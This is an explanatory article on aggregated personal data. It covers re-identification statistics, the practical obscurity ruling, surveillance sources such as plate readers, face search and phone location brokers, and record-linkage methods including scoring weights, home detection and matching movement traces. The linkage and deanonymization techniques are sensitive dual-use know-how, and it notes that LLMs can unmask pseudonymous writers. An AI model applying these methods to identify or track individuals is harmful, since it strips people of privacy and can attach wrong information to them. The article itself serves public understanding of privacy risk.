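# Aggregated personal data and how a capable AI system could exploit it

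## What is aggregated personal data, and why does it reveal more than its parts?

Aggregated personal data is information about the same people combined from separate records, often made by different organizations for different purposes. (Statisticians use "aggregate data" to mean nearly the opposite, totals in which individuals no longer appear.) The records may come from road cameras, shops, phones, public agencies or data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Governments, companies and criminals can all aggregate such records. Until recently, nobody had enough staff to read and connect more than a small part of them, but AI is removing that limit.

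Joan, an invented example, lives in a town of 10,000 people. A license plate reader, a camera that logs passing plates with the time, records her car near the county hospital every third Tuesday morning, but half the town drives past that hospital. Her pharmacy account lists ginger tablets, a very soft toothbrush, a mouthwash for sores and a thermometer, which anyone with minor ailments might buy. An app on her phone reports that the phone spent four hours in one wing of the hospital on each of those Tuesdays and then stayed at her house until Friday, though a part-time hospital employee's phone could show much the same pattern. Together, the three records suggest that Joan is having chemotherapy, even though none contains a diagnosis. The inference could be wrong, because she might be driving her sister to treatment, shopping for her, and working from home the rest of the week.

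Bringing Joan's records together is called aggregation. Because the records are of different kinds (a camera log, a shopping list, a set of coordinates), joining them into one picture is also data fusion. The result is the mosaic effect, in which items that reveal little alone reveal something sensitive in combination. Her phone contributed part of her pattern of life, which is a person's routine of places, times and contacts as reconstructed from data. Until someone joined the records, Joan had practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is available but too hard to find and connect.

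### Why a few facts single out one person

Suppose Joan's ZIP code, the US postal code, covers her town of 10,000 people. Most files record sex as one of two values, and about 25,000 dates of birth are possible over some 68 years. Together they allow about 50,000 combinations, an average of 0.2 residents for each. If birth dates fall at random, the chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares Joan's combination is (1 − 1/50,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 82 percent.

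In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census data and reported that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together probably made 87 percent of the US population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53 percent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 percent with county. Sweeney used the term quasi-identifier for a combination of ordinary facts that can identify a person as a name would.

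Golle (2006) repeated Sweeney's analysis in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*. He got a similar figure for counties but a much lower one for ZIP codes, 61 percent in the 1990 census and 63 percent in the 2000 census. He lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could not explain the gap, but he guessed that coarse age tables for ZIP codes in the 1990 census were partly responsible.

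Her counting rule may be another cause. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If the band held that many people or fewer, she counted them all as unique, and if it held more, she counted none. But if 4,380 people fell at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent would have a combination to themselves. The rule therefore overcounts unique people in bands below the threshold and undercounts them in bands above it. Since 87 percent of Americans were in bands below it, the overcount is probably larger.

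Golle used a formula that accounts for people sharing a birthday. If n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and year of birth, and births are spread evenly over the year, the expected share whose birthday no one else in the group has is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. This is 76 percent for a group of 100 and 58 percent for a group of 200, the median size he found for people under 50. His 63 percent figure is the better one to use, but the older 87 percent figure still circulates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites it in the introduction.

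ZIP code, sex and date of birth single out most people mainly because the date is exact to the day. When Golle kept only the year of birth, the share of people singled out fell from 63.3 percent to 0.2 percent. A hospital that publishes years of birth instead of full dates therefore exposes far fewer patients to this particular match. *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls Sweeney's work important but denies that it is an indictment of de-identification, the removal or blurring of identifying details. Golle's result lends some support to that view.

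### Places and times

Blurring helps much less with records of movement. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analyzed fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people, with each position recorded as an hour and the antenna that served the phone. Four such points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. When the researchers made the data coarser, uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. If that relationship holds, data ten times as coarse would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

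The arithmetic is the same as for birth dates, but with far more combinations. A network of 1,000 antennas and the 168 hours of a week would allow 168,000 different values for a single point, and each further point multiplies the possibilities. People do not move at random, though. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) examined phone data in which ten places accounted for more than 85 percent of the activity in an average trace. But Joan's ten places differ from her neighbor's, and she visits them at different hours.

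The share of people whom four data points single out varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a share of nearly 75 percent in mobile phone records from Shenzhen, China. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, reports 90 percent in three months of credit card records on 1.1 million people.

Critics replied that these datasets were too small. A larger dataset contains more people with nearly the same habits, so a person who stands out among a million people might not among twenty million. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of twenty million. Farzanehfar and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2013 study, tested his method on phone data for which they could check the result. From a sample of 200,000 people, the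 method predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the true share was about 70 percent.

"The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets" estimates that four location points would be enough to single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure comes from a model, and no one has measured it directly. The lower bound derived from the data is 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five.

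### Unique is not yet named

The 95 percent figure means that nobody else in the dataset passed through the same four points, but those points don't include a name. To link Joan's name to her trace, someone has to learn from another source where she was at four different hours when the network logged her phone.

Sweeney found such a source for medical data in the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many states were collecting hospital records that left out the name but kept the other details, and some of those files were for sale. *How unique am I?*, a page from the Data Privacy Lab project that Sweeney leads, reports that a voter list let her find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. The second source can also be a photograph. *Revealing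 urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that people have followed celebrities' rides through published New York taxi data by using paparazzi photographs that showed the cab's number.

Unique records can sometimes be matched to names. Sweeney and her team later reviewed 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, whose DNA profiles carried no names. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. She matched 241 of them, or 42 percent, to names, and the project confirmed 97 percent of the names, counting nicknames as correct, as Schneier reported in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013).

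Those results illustrate two measures for any system that searches for people. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, which was 97 percent here. Recall is the share of true cases it finds, which was about 40 percent here, since roughly 234 of the 579 volunteers were correctly named. The others may have been missing from the public lists, moved house, or shared their combination with someone else.

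A unique match can also be wrong. If a hospital file contains only one woman with Joan's birth date and ZIP code, she may still be a neighbor who is not on the voter list. Linking the two records would then attach Joan's name to her neighbor's illness. Software for joining records handles doubtful cases by giving a weight to each detail that agrees or conflicts.

### Practical obscurity

The term "practical obscurity" first appears, according to the Society of American Archivists, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI had compiled local, state and federal police reports into "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wanted the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission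 had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after their subjects had died but refused to release the fourth, Charles Medico's.

The journalists sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request, with exceptions. One exception covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably lead to an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The journalists asked only for matters of public record, such as arrests and convictions, and the appeals court gave great weight to the fact that anyone could already read the original entries at courthouses.

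The Supreme Court ruled for the government, finding that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information", a passage the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in its guidance to agencies. Without the FBI's help, a stranger who wanted Medico's history would have had to guess which courthouses to visit and search each one. Only Florida, Wisconsin and Oklahoma let the public have a summary of a person's criminal record, and those summaries could leave out arrests in other states. The Court also held that the public interest served by the Act is in exposing the conduct of agencies, and that a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little or nothing about that conduct. The ruling makes the kind of reporting that prompted the suit harder, since it protects the records of corrupt contractors as well as those of people with one old arrest.

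The Supreme Court also said that rap sheets are sometimes incomplete and sometimes contain information about other people with similar names. A compiled file can therefore reveal more than its parts and still include information about someone else.

The decision interprets a disclosure statute. It lets the FBI refuse to give its compilation to a stranger, but it does not stop the stranger from making one. It leaves the constitutional limits on location tracking to other cases. Outside the FBI's files, Medico was protected by the difficulty of searching for his records, and such searches are becoming easier. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, summarize, infer from and write text. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as web search or a database. Lermen and colleagues argue from their experiments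 that LLMs have already ended practical obscurity for people who write online under a pseudonym.

### Collecting, connecting, acting

Arguments about surveillance often confuse three separate questions: what organizations collect, what they connect, and what they act on. Joan's records had all been collected for ordinary purposes before anyone took an interest in her, and the harm to her privacy began when someone connected them. The dispute over Medico's rap sheet was also entirely about connecting records, since nobody claimed that the courts should not have kept their own entries.

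People can act on a connection whether or not it is right. Suppose an employer buys the joined file and passes Joan over for promotion because it suggests she has cancer. If she does, the file has disclosed her illness. But she may only have been driving her sister to the hospital, in which case she loses the promotion over an illness she does not have, and she cannot correct the mistake unless somebody shows her the file.

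## Where does the data come from, and what can each source show?

Each record about Joan was incomplete. The camera did not log the driver, the pharmacy could not know whom she was shopping for, and the app did not have her name. Larger collections have similar gaps, and these determine which sources someone has to combine to follow or identify a person.

### License plate readers

The software in a license plate reader turns the picture of each plate into text. If the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles, police get an alert. The system also stores sightings of everyone else's cars, so police can look them up later.

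The leading US vendor is Flock Safety, founded in 2017. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) gives three counts of its cameras: over 120,000 by the company's estimate, about 110,000 on a map that volunteers maintain, and as many as 175,000 on a private researcher's list. About half of the mapped cameras are in California, Texas, Georgia, Florida and Ohio. Georgia has 80 per 100,000 residents, and the map shows only one camera in Alaska.

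Flock said in February 2026 that its network processes more than 20 billion vehicle reads a month, a figure repeated in Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras*. That is about 5,500 reads a day for each of its 120,000 cameras. The rate is similar in Oakland, California, where 293 readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, or about 6,000 a day each, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture a Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. Very few of Oakland's reads flagged a crime, and most of those that did were stolen-plate alerts. Flock estimates that its cameras helped in more than a million investigations in 2025, which would be one for every 240,000 reads at the February rate.

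A man in Norfolk, Virginia, learned that Flock's cameras had logged his car 526 times in four months, about four times a day.

Police can search data from far more cameras than their own. Michigan Public (2026) put the number of law enforcement agencies with Flock contracts at more than 5,000, and Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share the data across jurisdictions. Each customer chooses whom to share with, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, but Mountain View, California, shut its cameras down after learning that Flock had passed its data to agencies the city had never approved. In August 2026 Flock said cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration. Outsiders have trouble checking who controls each camera, because the 1,517 agencies that publish a page about their use of Flock list a total of 39,465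 cameras, 36 percent of the number on the volunteers' map.

Police can search Flock's camera records without a plate number. The cameras also log a car's make, model, color and other identifying details, and officers can search for a description such as a bumper sticker (Fortune, 2026). Other Flock tools combine sightings of one car into a record of its movements or identify cars that repeatedly appear together.

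License plate cameras record a car only when it passes them, so its route between two cameras is a guess. State registration files link the plate to the owner's name, but the owner may have lent the car to someone else. Flock normally keeps its records for 30 days and plans to cut that to seven from January 2027. Older records can be searched only if police have saved a copy.

Some of the points are wrong because cameras misread plates. Flock says that its system reads plates correctly 96 percent of the time, but Roseville, California, found that its own cameras did so only 29 percent of the time. A misread usually leaves a gap in one car's trail and may add a false point to another's. It sets off an alert only if the wrong number happens to be on a wanted list, so Jalopnik overstates the danger when it calculates that even a 4 percent error rate could mean 800 million wrongful tickets, arrests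 and police encounters a month.

### Face search

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, so that pictures of the same person produce similar numbers. To identify a stranger, the software compares the numbers for that person's face with those of every face in a gallery and reports any face whose similarity is above a cutoff. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

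Clearview AI sells face searches to police and government agencies. It says its gallery holds more than 70 billion images from public websites, including news media, mugshot sites and social media (Clearview AI, 2026). That averages eight or nine images for every person alive, though many people have none and others have thousands. In 2022, the company said that a search returned matching pictures with links to the pages where they appeared, and that the investigator had to work out the name. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* describes an experimental tool that would do this research automatically, but Clearview says no police force has used it. The website PimEyes sells face searches to the general public.

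The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face recognition software on photos of people whose identities it knows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarizes the results. In one test, the best system searched for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million others. NIST set the cutoff so that about one in 300 searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match. At that setting, the system missed about one in 2,000 of the people who were in the gallery.

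Those are close to ideal conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), an earlier edition, attributes its low error rates mostly to cooperative mugshots, taken face-on in good light. The Federation of American Scientists describes another comparison, in which the share of people missed rose from about one in 500 to about one in 30 when the picture came from a kiosk and the gallery held visa photographs. Pictures from surveillance cameras are even worse, since the face may be small, turned away or half covered. Nobody has a large collection of such pictures with known identities, so there is no reliable error rate for them.

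Clearview's gallery is also more than 40,000 times as large as the one in the mugshot test, so a stranger is much more likely to have a lookalike in it. A face search can therefore suggest a name to check, but cannot establish who the person is. US Customs and Border Protection is buying 15 Clearview licenses, and FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* quotes the agency as saying that it takes no enforcement action based only on the tool's leads. A face search cannot find a person who has no pictures online.

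### Pooled video

Shops, landlords and residents own many of the cameras in a city. Platforms such as Fusus, from the police equipment company Axon, let them share live video with a police control room. Police can then watch a street without installing a camera there.

Video shows what people did, what they wore and whom they were with. It doesn't give their names, and it stops showing them when they leave the frame, unless another camera picks them up. Owners often record over old footage within weeks. Finding someone used to require watching the footage, but Flock now sells a tool that lets an officer search it by typing a description of a person's clothes. Flock says it does not run face recognition.

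Police can also search their own files alongside the camera records. According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock's Nova software combines an agency's case files, emergency calls, license plate scans and jail records with public records and material from the open internet.

### Satellites

The sharpest commercial satellite photographs have pixels about 30 centimeters wide. A car covers roughly 15 by 6 pixels, which is enough to tell it from a truck and sometimes to guess what type of car it is, while a human head seen from above covers about one pixel.

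A better camera would not be enough to fix this. The finest detail a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × λ × h ÷ D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the distance to the ground and D is the width of the mirror. For green light and an altitude of 500 kilometers, 30-centimeter detail requires a mirror about 1.1 meters wide. Recognizing a face would take perhaps 30 pixels across it, or 5-millimeter detail, which requires a mirror 67 meters wide. The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror is 2.4 meters wide. Even with a large enough mirror, turbulence in the air would blur the picture, and most faces would be turned away from the camera.

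Satellites in low orbit move at more than seven kilometers a second, so each one has a given street in view for only a few minutes. The company Planet photographs most of the world's land about once a day, at about three meters per pixel. Operators of sharper satellites can photograph a chosen place several times a day, weather permitting. That is frequent enough to see a building go up, count the cars outside a factory or notice that a truck has left, but not to follow a moving car, which can be a hundred kilometers away by the next picture.

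Radar satellites send out their own pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The best commercial ones show detail of 25 centimeters or finer. Their images can show vehicles, ships and changes in the ground, but not color or license plate numbers.

Other satellites detect radio transmissions. Several fly together, receive the same signal at slightly different moments, and use the differences to calculate where it came from. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so the timing must be very precise. The method works well for ship radars, military radios and devices that jam GPS. It usually can't locate an ordinary mobile phone, because the phone's signal is too weak and too many other phones are transmitting nearby. It also can't locate a transmitter that is switched off.

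Joan has little to fear from any of these satellites alone. They could show that a car like hers was in her drive on Tuesday, but she would be hard to pick out in the image.

### Baltimore's planes

Unlike a satellite, an aircraft can stay over a city and keep filming. Baltimore's police department tried this from May to October 2020. A contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, flew up to three planes over the city in daylight. Their cameras took a picture every second, each covering about 32 square miles, and on a clear day the planes together could cover about 90 percent of the city.

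The pictures were less sharp than the best satellite images. A person was a dot of about one pixel, with no visible face, sex or race. But there was a new picture every second, so an analyst could follow the dot from one to the next. The program was for investigating murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. After a shooting, an analyst would find the dots that were at the scene when it happened, then trace where they went and where they had come from.

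The images from the planes didn't show who a dot was, so the analyst looked for a place where it had passed a street camera or a license plate reader on the ground, which might show a face, clothes or a plate. The planes also recorded the dot's route between ground cameras, which plate readers alone would miss. If a dot went into a house, the analyst could look for a name in the property records for that address.

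The analyst could lose a dot when it went under a bridge or into a crowd, and nobody could follow anything after dark. Footage from the next morning's flight did not show whether the person who left a house was the one who had entered it the night before. But an analyst who tracked a dot to the same house evening after evening would have good reason to guess that it was the same person.

### From a phone app to a buyer

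Suppose Joan checks a weather app while she waits at the hospital. She has let the app use her location to show the local forecast. The app also has space for an advertisement, which an advertising company's code inside the app offers for sale through an online exchange.

The offer is called a bid request. It can include her phone's coordinates and model, the time, her internet address, the name of the app and an advertising identifier, which is a string of characters that the phone's operating system assigns for advertisers to use. The exchange sends the request to many possible bidders, who typically have about a tenth of a second to respond. The winner shows Joan an advertisement for umbrellas, but the others have also received her location.

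Exchanges generally forbid bidders to keep such data for other purposes, but a company that has received a record can copy it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting data from auctions it had not won. A broker can also pay app developers to include code that sends it location data directly.

The broker groups the records by advertising identifier, which gives a path for each phone, and sells the data. One buyer might use it to count the people who visit a shop. Another might outline the hospital on a map, request every phone that was inside on a Tuesday morning, and look up where each one is overnight. That buyer could then easily guess Joan's address, even though her name was never in the record.

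In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million phones, an average of about 4,000 points each. Its reporters needed only minutes to identify phones' owners using other public information. They followed President Trump's movements through the phone of a Secret Service agent who traveled with him.

The data is patchy, however. Many apps report a location only while someone is using them. Some coordinates are estimated from the phone's internet address and can be miles off. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission to read the advertising identifier, and many people refuse, which makes it harder to link one day's records to the next. A phone can also be away from its owner or carried by someone else.

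Besides locations, brokers collect and sell property records, voter registrations, bankruptcy records, and purchase and browsing histories. By early 2022 LexisNexis was advertising more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. These files usually include names, which makes them useful for identifying the owner of a phone that appears in location data without a name.

### What US intelligence agencies buy

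US intelligence agencies use the term "commercially available information" (CAI) for data that anyone can buy. A panel of outside advisers completed a study of it for the Director of National Intelligence in January 2022. The director's office released a redacted version in June 2023. The panel concluded that CAI now includes sensitive details about nearly everyone that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. For example, it said phone records could be used to identify everyone who attended a protest.

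The panel also found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying. They had tried to list their purchases in early 2021, but the results were incomplete and unreliable, so the panel asked only for samples. Some data came from other agencies without a separate purchase, and some was included in contracts for services. The samples therefore showed that agencies were buying sensitive data, but not how much. The panel also left out data sold only to governments, which now seems to include Clearview's face searches.

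The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world, without a warrant. The seller did not separate American locations from foreign ones, so the DIA moved the American ones into a separate database after they arrived. DIA staff needed approval from lawyers and senior officials to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. But the DIA had set this restriction itself, and it applied only after the DIA had the data.

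The advisers did not want the purchases to stop. Foreign governments can buy the same data, and the Department of Homeland Security told the panel that commercial records help its analysts avoid mistaking one person for another. The panel recommended that agencies catalog what they buy, agree on common standards and treat sensitive data more strictly. Haines's office issued a framework with similar measures in May 2024.

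In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked list of the tools available across Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including location data harvested from smartphones. *clearview*, a collection of posts by Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt, discusses the list and links to an earlier post on documents about the border agency's use of advertising data to track people's movements. The list does not show how often officers use the tools or how many people the data covers, so there is still no public total for what the government buys.

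### Government files, intercepts and stolen data

Government records usually include a full name and often an official number, because people have to give these details to pay tax, claim a benefit, register a car or cross a border. Tax files show income and employers. Health insurance claims show diagnoses, treatments and a home address, and US immigration officers have used them to look for people. Vehicle registrations link a license plate to its owner. At the US border, the government deletes citizens' face recognition photos after 12 hours but keeps those of noncitizens for 75 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

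These files are better at showing who someone is than where they are today. An address may be years old, wages paid in cash may never appear, and a person who has never claimed a benefit will not be in the benefit agency's files. The files are also held by different agencies, under different rules and often in incompatible systems.

Intercepted communications are much more current. An agency can tap a cable or order a company to hand over messages, and may learn what two people said and when. Encryption can hide the words, but the time of a call and the numbers at each end often remain visible. Those numbers may not identify the callers, because the phones may be borrowed or prepaid. Interception also requires legal powers or technical access that private companies and most criminals lack.

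Breached databases are files that hackers have stolen and then sold or published, and anyone willing to break the law can use them. The 2017 theft from Equifax, a US credit bureau, exposed the names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of about 147 million people. Birth dates and Social Security numbers rarely change, so they stay useful for years. Other stolen files contain email addresses and passwords, which can connect accounts that a person meant to keep apart. Sellers also pass off old or invented records as new, and the victims have no way to correct them. Legitimate companies can be tempted to use such files too. SlashGear reports that Flock considered adding breached data to Nova but decided against it.

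| Source | Identifier carried | Coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| License plate readers | Plate and appearance of the car | More than 100,000 Flock cameras in the US | Driver, and route between cameras |
| Face search | Face | More than 70 billion images at Clearview | People with no pictures online; poor photographs |
| Pooled video | Face, clothing and behavior | Places where owners share their cameras | Name, and anything outside the frame |
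| Satellites | Shape and position of vehicles and buildings; radio signals | Most of the world's land, at intervals | Faces, plates and continuous movement |
| Baltimore's planes | None; a moving dot | Up to about 90 percent of the city in daylight | Identity, nights and indoor movement |
| Phone location data | Advertising identifier | Phones with apps that share location | Name, and times when no app reports |
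| Broker files | Name, address, phone number or email | Most US adults | Errors and outdated details |
| Government records | Name and official number | People who deal with the agency | Current location and unreported activity |
| Intercepted communications | Phone number or account | People whose messages an agency can reach | Encrypted content and borrowed phones |
| Breached databases | Name, official number, email or password | Customers of the organizations that hackers robbed | Age and authenticity of the records |

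## How are separate records joined into one profile?

A plate sighting and a registration file both contain the plate number, so a computer can join them by matching that number. Most of Joan's records have no number in common. Her pharmacy has her name and address, the voter list has her name and birth date, and advertising companies have only her phone's advertising identifier. Deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person or thing is called entity resolution, though statisticians often call it record linkage.

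In 1946 Halbert Dunn, chief of the US National Office of Vital Statistics, imagined that each person creates a "Book of Life" whose pages are records of birth, marriage, health and death. He thought that putting each person's birth certificate number on all their records would be enough to bind the pages together. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) notes that Social Security and passport numbers have partly achieved this. But many files lack such identifiers, and privacy rules often stop organizations from sharing them. Joining files then means comparing names, dates and addresses, which may be misspelled or out of date.

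### Narrowing down the pairs

Joining records begins with standardization. One file may contain "Joan Cook, 12 Oak St. W." on a single line, while another has "COOK, JOAN R" and "12 West Oak Street" in separate columns. Software splits both into the same fields and writes each field in a consistent format.

The next problem is the number of comparisons. Two files of 300 million people each contain 90 quadrillion possible pairs. Comparing only records with the same birth date, a shortcut known as blocking, cuts that to about 4 trillion. But if one file has Joan's birth date wrong, the software won't compare her two records, so engineers often run a second round that uses other fields, such as surname and ZIP code.

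Newcombe and colleagues built the first automatic system in 1959, to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. That made 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer could link only ten records a minute, so they compared two records only if the surnames had the same Soundex code, which represents roughly how a name sounds. Ayad and Ayot, for example, both become A300. According to Binette and Steorts, the system found about 98.3 percent of the true matches (its recall), and about 99.3 percent of its links were correct (its precision).

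### Scoring a pair

Fellegi and Sunter turned Newcombe's method into a general theory in 1969, and it is still in use. The free program Splink applies their model to records of people, companies and other things (*Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink*, Real World Data Science, 2023).

The model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair gains a weight of log₂(m/u) bits, and each bit doubles the odds of a match. If the field disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

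Suppose a data broker has a record with Joan's birth date, surname and ZIP code, and wants to find her one entry in a file of 300 million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is hers are 1 to 300 million, or about 2 to the power −28.2. A 60-year span contains 21,900 possible birth dates. Suppose also that one person in 1,000 has her surname and one in 30,000 lives in her ZIP code.

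| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/21,900 | +14.3 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 0.9 | 1/1,000 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| ZIP code | 0.8 | 1/30,000 | +14.6 | −2.3 |

If all three fields agree, the weights add up to 38.7 bits. Subtracting the 28.2 bits the broker started with leaves about 10.5 bits, or odds of about 1,500 to 1 that the entry is Joan's.

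If the ZIP codes disagree, the odds that an entry with Joan's surname and birth date is hers fall to about 1 to 80. In a file that large, about 14 strangers would match her on both by chance. Her own entry has only a 17 percent chance of matching on both and having a different ZIP code. Dividing 14 by 0.17 gives roughly 80.

The size of the file matters as much as the evidence. In a hospital file of 30,000 patients that is known to include Joan, her surname and birth date alone would give odds of about 620 to 1 that a matching record is hers. Searches of whole populations produce so many false alarms because the files are so large.

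Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. If one person in 100 had Joan's surname, the odds with all three fields agreeing would be 150 to 1 instead of 1,500 to 1. In an example from MoJ Analytical Services, part of the UK Ministry of Justice, two records agree on an uncommon first name, surname and birth date. The pair has a weight of 15.69 bits, or odds of about 53,000 to 1. The rarity of each value contributes around 5 bits, and without those contributions the odds would be close to even.

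### Twins, relatives and neighbors

Adding up the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, so that agreement on one does not make agreement on another more likely. The figures in Joan's example imply that only about one person in 2,200 has a double with the same surname, birth date and ZIP code. But about one American baby in 30 is a twin, and twins usually share all three at least until they grow up. For a twin who still lives at home, the odds of 1,500 to 1 are far too high. First names would help tell the twins apart, but adding the street address would only raise the score further.

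Records of a father and son with the same name can be mistaken for records of one person. Binette and Steorts show two records of killings that witnesses reported to a United Nations commission after El Salvador's civil war. The name is Julian Andres Ramos Rojas in one and "Jiliam Rmaos" in the other, and both have the same municipality and date of death. They look like records of the same man, with a scanning error in the second, but they could be of a father and son who died together.

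People in dormitories and care homes share an address without being related. A surname that is rare nationally may be common in one immigrant neighborhood. Using the national figure for u, the probability that two different people's records agree on a field, would then make a coincidence look like strong evidence that the records belong to the same person.

Software can estimate how fields depend on each other, but this doesn't always improve matching. Binette and Steorts cite tests by Xu and colleagues in which allowing for dependence helped when the fields were poor at distinguishing people, but a simple model that ignored dependence did about as well when the fields were good at it.

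### Thresholds and groups

In Fellegi and Sunter's method, software links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one and leaves the rest for a person to check. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective and notes that it is often based on a manual review of sample pairs.

One way to set the threshold for linking two records is to compare the harm from a wrong link with the harm from a missed one. If a wrong link does 1,000 times as much harm, software should link only pairs with odds above 1,000 to 1 of being the same person. But the company that sets the threshold may not be the one harmed. If a broker links Joan to another woman's debts, the broker loses little, even though Joan may be refused a loan.

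Strict matching rules can also do harm. Georgia's "exact match" law put voter registrations on hold over typing errors and different spellings of a name. Binette and Steorts cite research showing that the law could mostly affect non-white voters.

Once the pairs are scored, software has to sort the records into groups, one for each person. If record A matches B, and B matches C, then A and C must also belong to the same person. Suppose A is William Smith, born in 1950, B is W. Smith, with no birth date, and C is William Smith, born in 1980, all at the same address. The birth years in A and C conflict, but each record could match B. If the software accepts both links, it merges two people into one profile.

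IBM's *Unresolve* describes how a system can detect such an error. The system has joined a record for Will Smith to William Smith Sr., who has the same address and phone number. Later a record arrives for Will Smith Jr., with a credit card number and the same email address as the first Will Smith. The new record gives the system enough information to split the merged record into two people, who would otherwise have stayed joined.

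### Joining records by place and time

Platforms built before LLMs typically joined datasets through shared identifiers such as names and phone numbers, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Behavior can link records that have no identifier in common. Researchers have matched people by their film ratings, and LLMs can match them by what they write, but older software can already do a lot of this matching using places and times.

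A phone owner's home is the easiest place to infer from location data. *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (Recalde, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides the map into squares and adds up the time the phone spends in each one at night. The square with the most time is probably home. The software then divides that square into smaller ones to find where the location points are densest. If there are no nighttime points, it uses weekend days instead. Adding up time works better than counting points, because a phone may report its position many times during a short visit.

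The researchers tested the software on travel data from 377 people around Boston and on ten volunteers who had given their home coordinates. With the best settings, the average error was as low as 22.3 meters, which is often close enough to identify the house or the one next door, though in an apartment building it would leave dozens of possible households.

Methods for inferring where someone lives usually assume that people spend the night at home, which fails for night-shift workers and people with two homes. Sparse data makes any guess less reliable. *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* (2024) found that even well-established methods can place a person's home in significantly different locations. *Domestic and international mobility trends in the United Kingdom* explains that Facebook removes users without a consistent overnight location from its data on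 how people mix. An investigator looking for one particular person can't discard difficult cases the way researchers studying millions of people can.

A similar calculation for weekday hours suggests a workplace. If Joan lives with her husband, property records might list both their names at the address where a phone is located overnight. If that phone is at Joan's office during the day, it is probably hers.

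Two sets of movement records can also be matched without finding anyone's home. In *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017) used a week of records from Singapore, covering 2.8 million phone users and 3.3 million public transport cards. For each card tap, they looked for phones that had made a call or sent a text nearby at about the same time. They ruled out any phone that was too far away at the time of a tap to belong to the cardholder, then chose the remaining phone whose calls and texts coincided with the card's taps most often.

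For people who made three or four trips a day, the researchers expected this method to match a card to the right phone 16.8 percent of the time after one week and more than 55 percent of the time after four. These figures are estimates because the researchers had no list of which card belonged to which phone. They regarded the estimates as lower bounds because the method was simple. Their phone records also contained only calls and texts, and more frequent records would allow faster matching.

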